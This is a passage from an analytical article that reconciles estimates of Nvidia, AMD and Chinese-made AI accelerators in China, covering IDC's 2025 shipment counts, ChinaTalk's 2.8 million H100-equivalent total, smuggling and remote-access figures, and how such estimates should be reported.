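That makes a broader definition the most likely explanation. IDC may count any card that goes into a server to run AI, including the L20 and workstation cards. Between $2.9 billion and $8.6 billion of Nvidia's China revenue in fiscal 2026 remains unexplained. Spread over 1.7 million cards, that is $1,700 to $5,000 each, which is far too low for H20s but believable for lower-grade cards. If IDC also counts gaming cards in servers, some of the money would come from ordinary gaming revenue instead. Chinese internet companies reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards in 2026, so they do buy graphics cards on this scale.

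IDC's own figures show how much definitions can matter. Its estimate for accelerated servers in 2024 was $22.1 billion, up 134% from 2023. A report IDC wrote with the server maker Inspur, as summarised by the journalist Gu, put China's AI computing market in 2024 at $19.0 billion, up 87%.

Inventory can explain only part of the gap. Server makers could have bought H20s in late 2024 and shipped them in finished servers in 2025, which would add about 270,000 if they carried over a full quarter's sales. Nvidia sold only about 1.5 million H20s to China over the chip's lifetime, so IDC's 2.2 million would be too high even if all of those H20s had shipped in 2025.

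Smuggling is also too small to explain the gap. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, and the top of its range is about 750,000, assuming the same mix of models, which is less than half the gap. Smuggled chips also probably wouldn't appear in a count of vendors' shipments, and smuggling wouldn't explain why AMD's figure is high too.

Even if 270,000 chips came from stock and 280,000 from smuggling, about 1.2 million cards would remain. Until IDC publishes a breakdown by model, an analyst shouldn't use its total as a count of H20-class accelerators or multiply it by 0.15 as if every Nvidia card were an H20.

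IDC's 55% share for Nvidia and Epoch AI's finding that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power can both be true, because IDC's share counts cards regardless of their speed. Even if all 2.2 million Nvidia cards were as fast as an H20, they would amount to 330,000 H100-equivalents, well below Epoch's figure of 530,000 for Huawei's 2025 production.

### ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million

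ChinaTalk's total is broader than either IDC's count or the estimate for fiscal 2025 because it includes chips from every vendor since 2020, as well as remote access.

| Part of the total | H100-equivalents | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases from foreign vendors | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
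| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The legal purchases include about 121,000 A800s and a small number of AMD chips. Among Chinese vendors, Huawei provides about 700,000 H100-equivalents, followed by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with about 70,000. The total excludes pending orders and includes any chips that have burned out.

The 575,000 H100-equivalents added in fiscal 2025 would be about a fifth of ChinaTalk's total. The two estimates are not independent, because both use Epoch AI's H20 prices and the fiscal 2025 estimate also uses ChinaTalk's remote-access figure.

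ChinaTalk describes 1.8 million to 4.8 million as a 90% range, but those figures are almost exactly the sums of the four lower bounds and the four upper bounds. If the errors are independent, that range is too wide, as with ChinaTalk's smuggling range, and a 90% range would be closer to 2.2 million to 4.0 million.

IDC counts 4 million cards in 2025 alone, almost as many as the roughly 4.4 million legal and domestic chips that ChinaTalk counts over about five years. This is another sign that IDC includes cards that ChinaTalk doesn't. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million for all years can't be compared directly with IDC's, because it is in H100-equivalents and most of the chips are much weaker than an H100.

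ChinaTalk also commissioned a separate estimate based on how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. It too came to roughly 2.8 million, and the two estimates were compared only after both were finished. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates are uncertain enough that they could match by chance.

A reader of the article suggested checking the total against a Chinese government speech, which put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) If the speech meant 16-bit arithmetic, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, within 12% of ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million excluding remote access. An H100 runs twice as fast at 8-bit, so if the speech meant 8-bit arithmetic, the official figure equals only about 800,000 H100s, less than Chinese-made chips alone contribute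 in ChinaTalk's tally.

The remote-access line remains the hardest to check. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent. ChinaTalk's figure would mean that Chinese firms had access to about 11% of that supply. That share is possible, but the comparison doesn't confirm that they used it.

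### How to report the result

A published estimate should state which quantity it measures, the dates, the range, the starting evidence and what it leaves out. For official sales in fiscal 2025, one sentence can do this:

Firms headquartered in mainland China or Hong Kong officially bought about 1.06 million Nvidia H20s between 29 January 2024 and 26 January 2025 (plausible range 0.75 million to 1.29 million). Together, these chips have the same peak 8-bit arithmetic speed as about 159,000 H100s. The estimate is based on analysts' estimates of H20 revenue and a price of about $12,200 per chip. It excludes smuggled chips, rented capacity, lower-grade cards and other vendors' chips.
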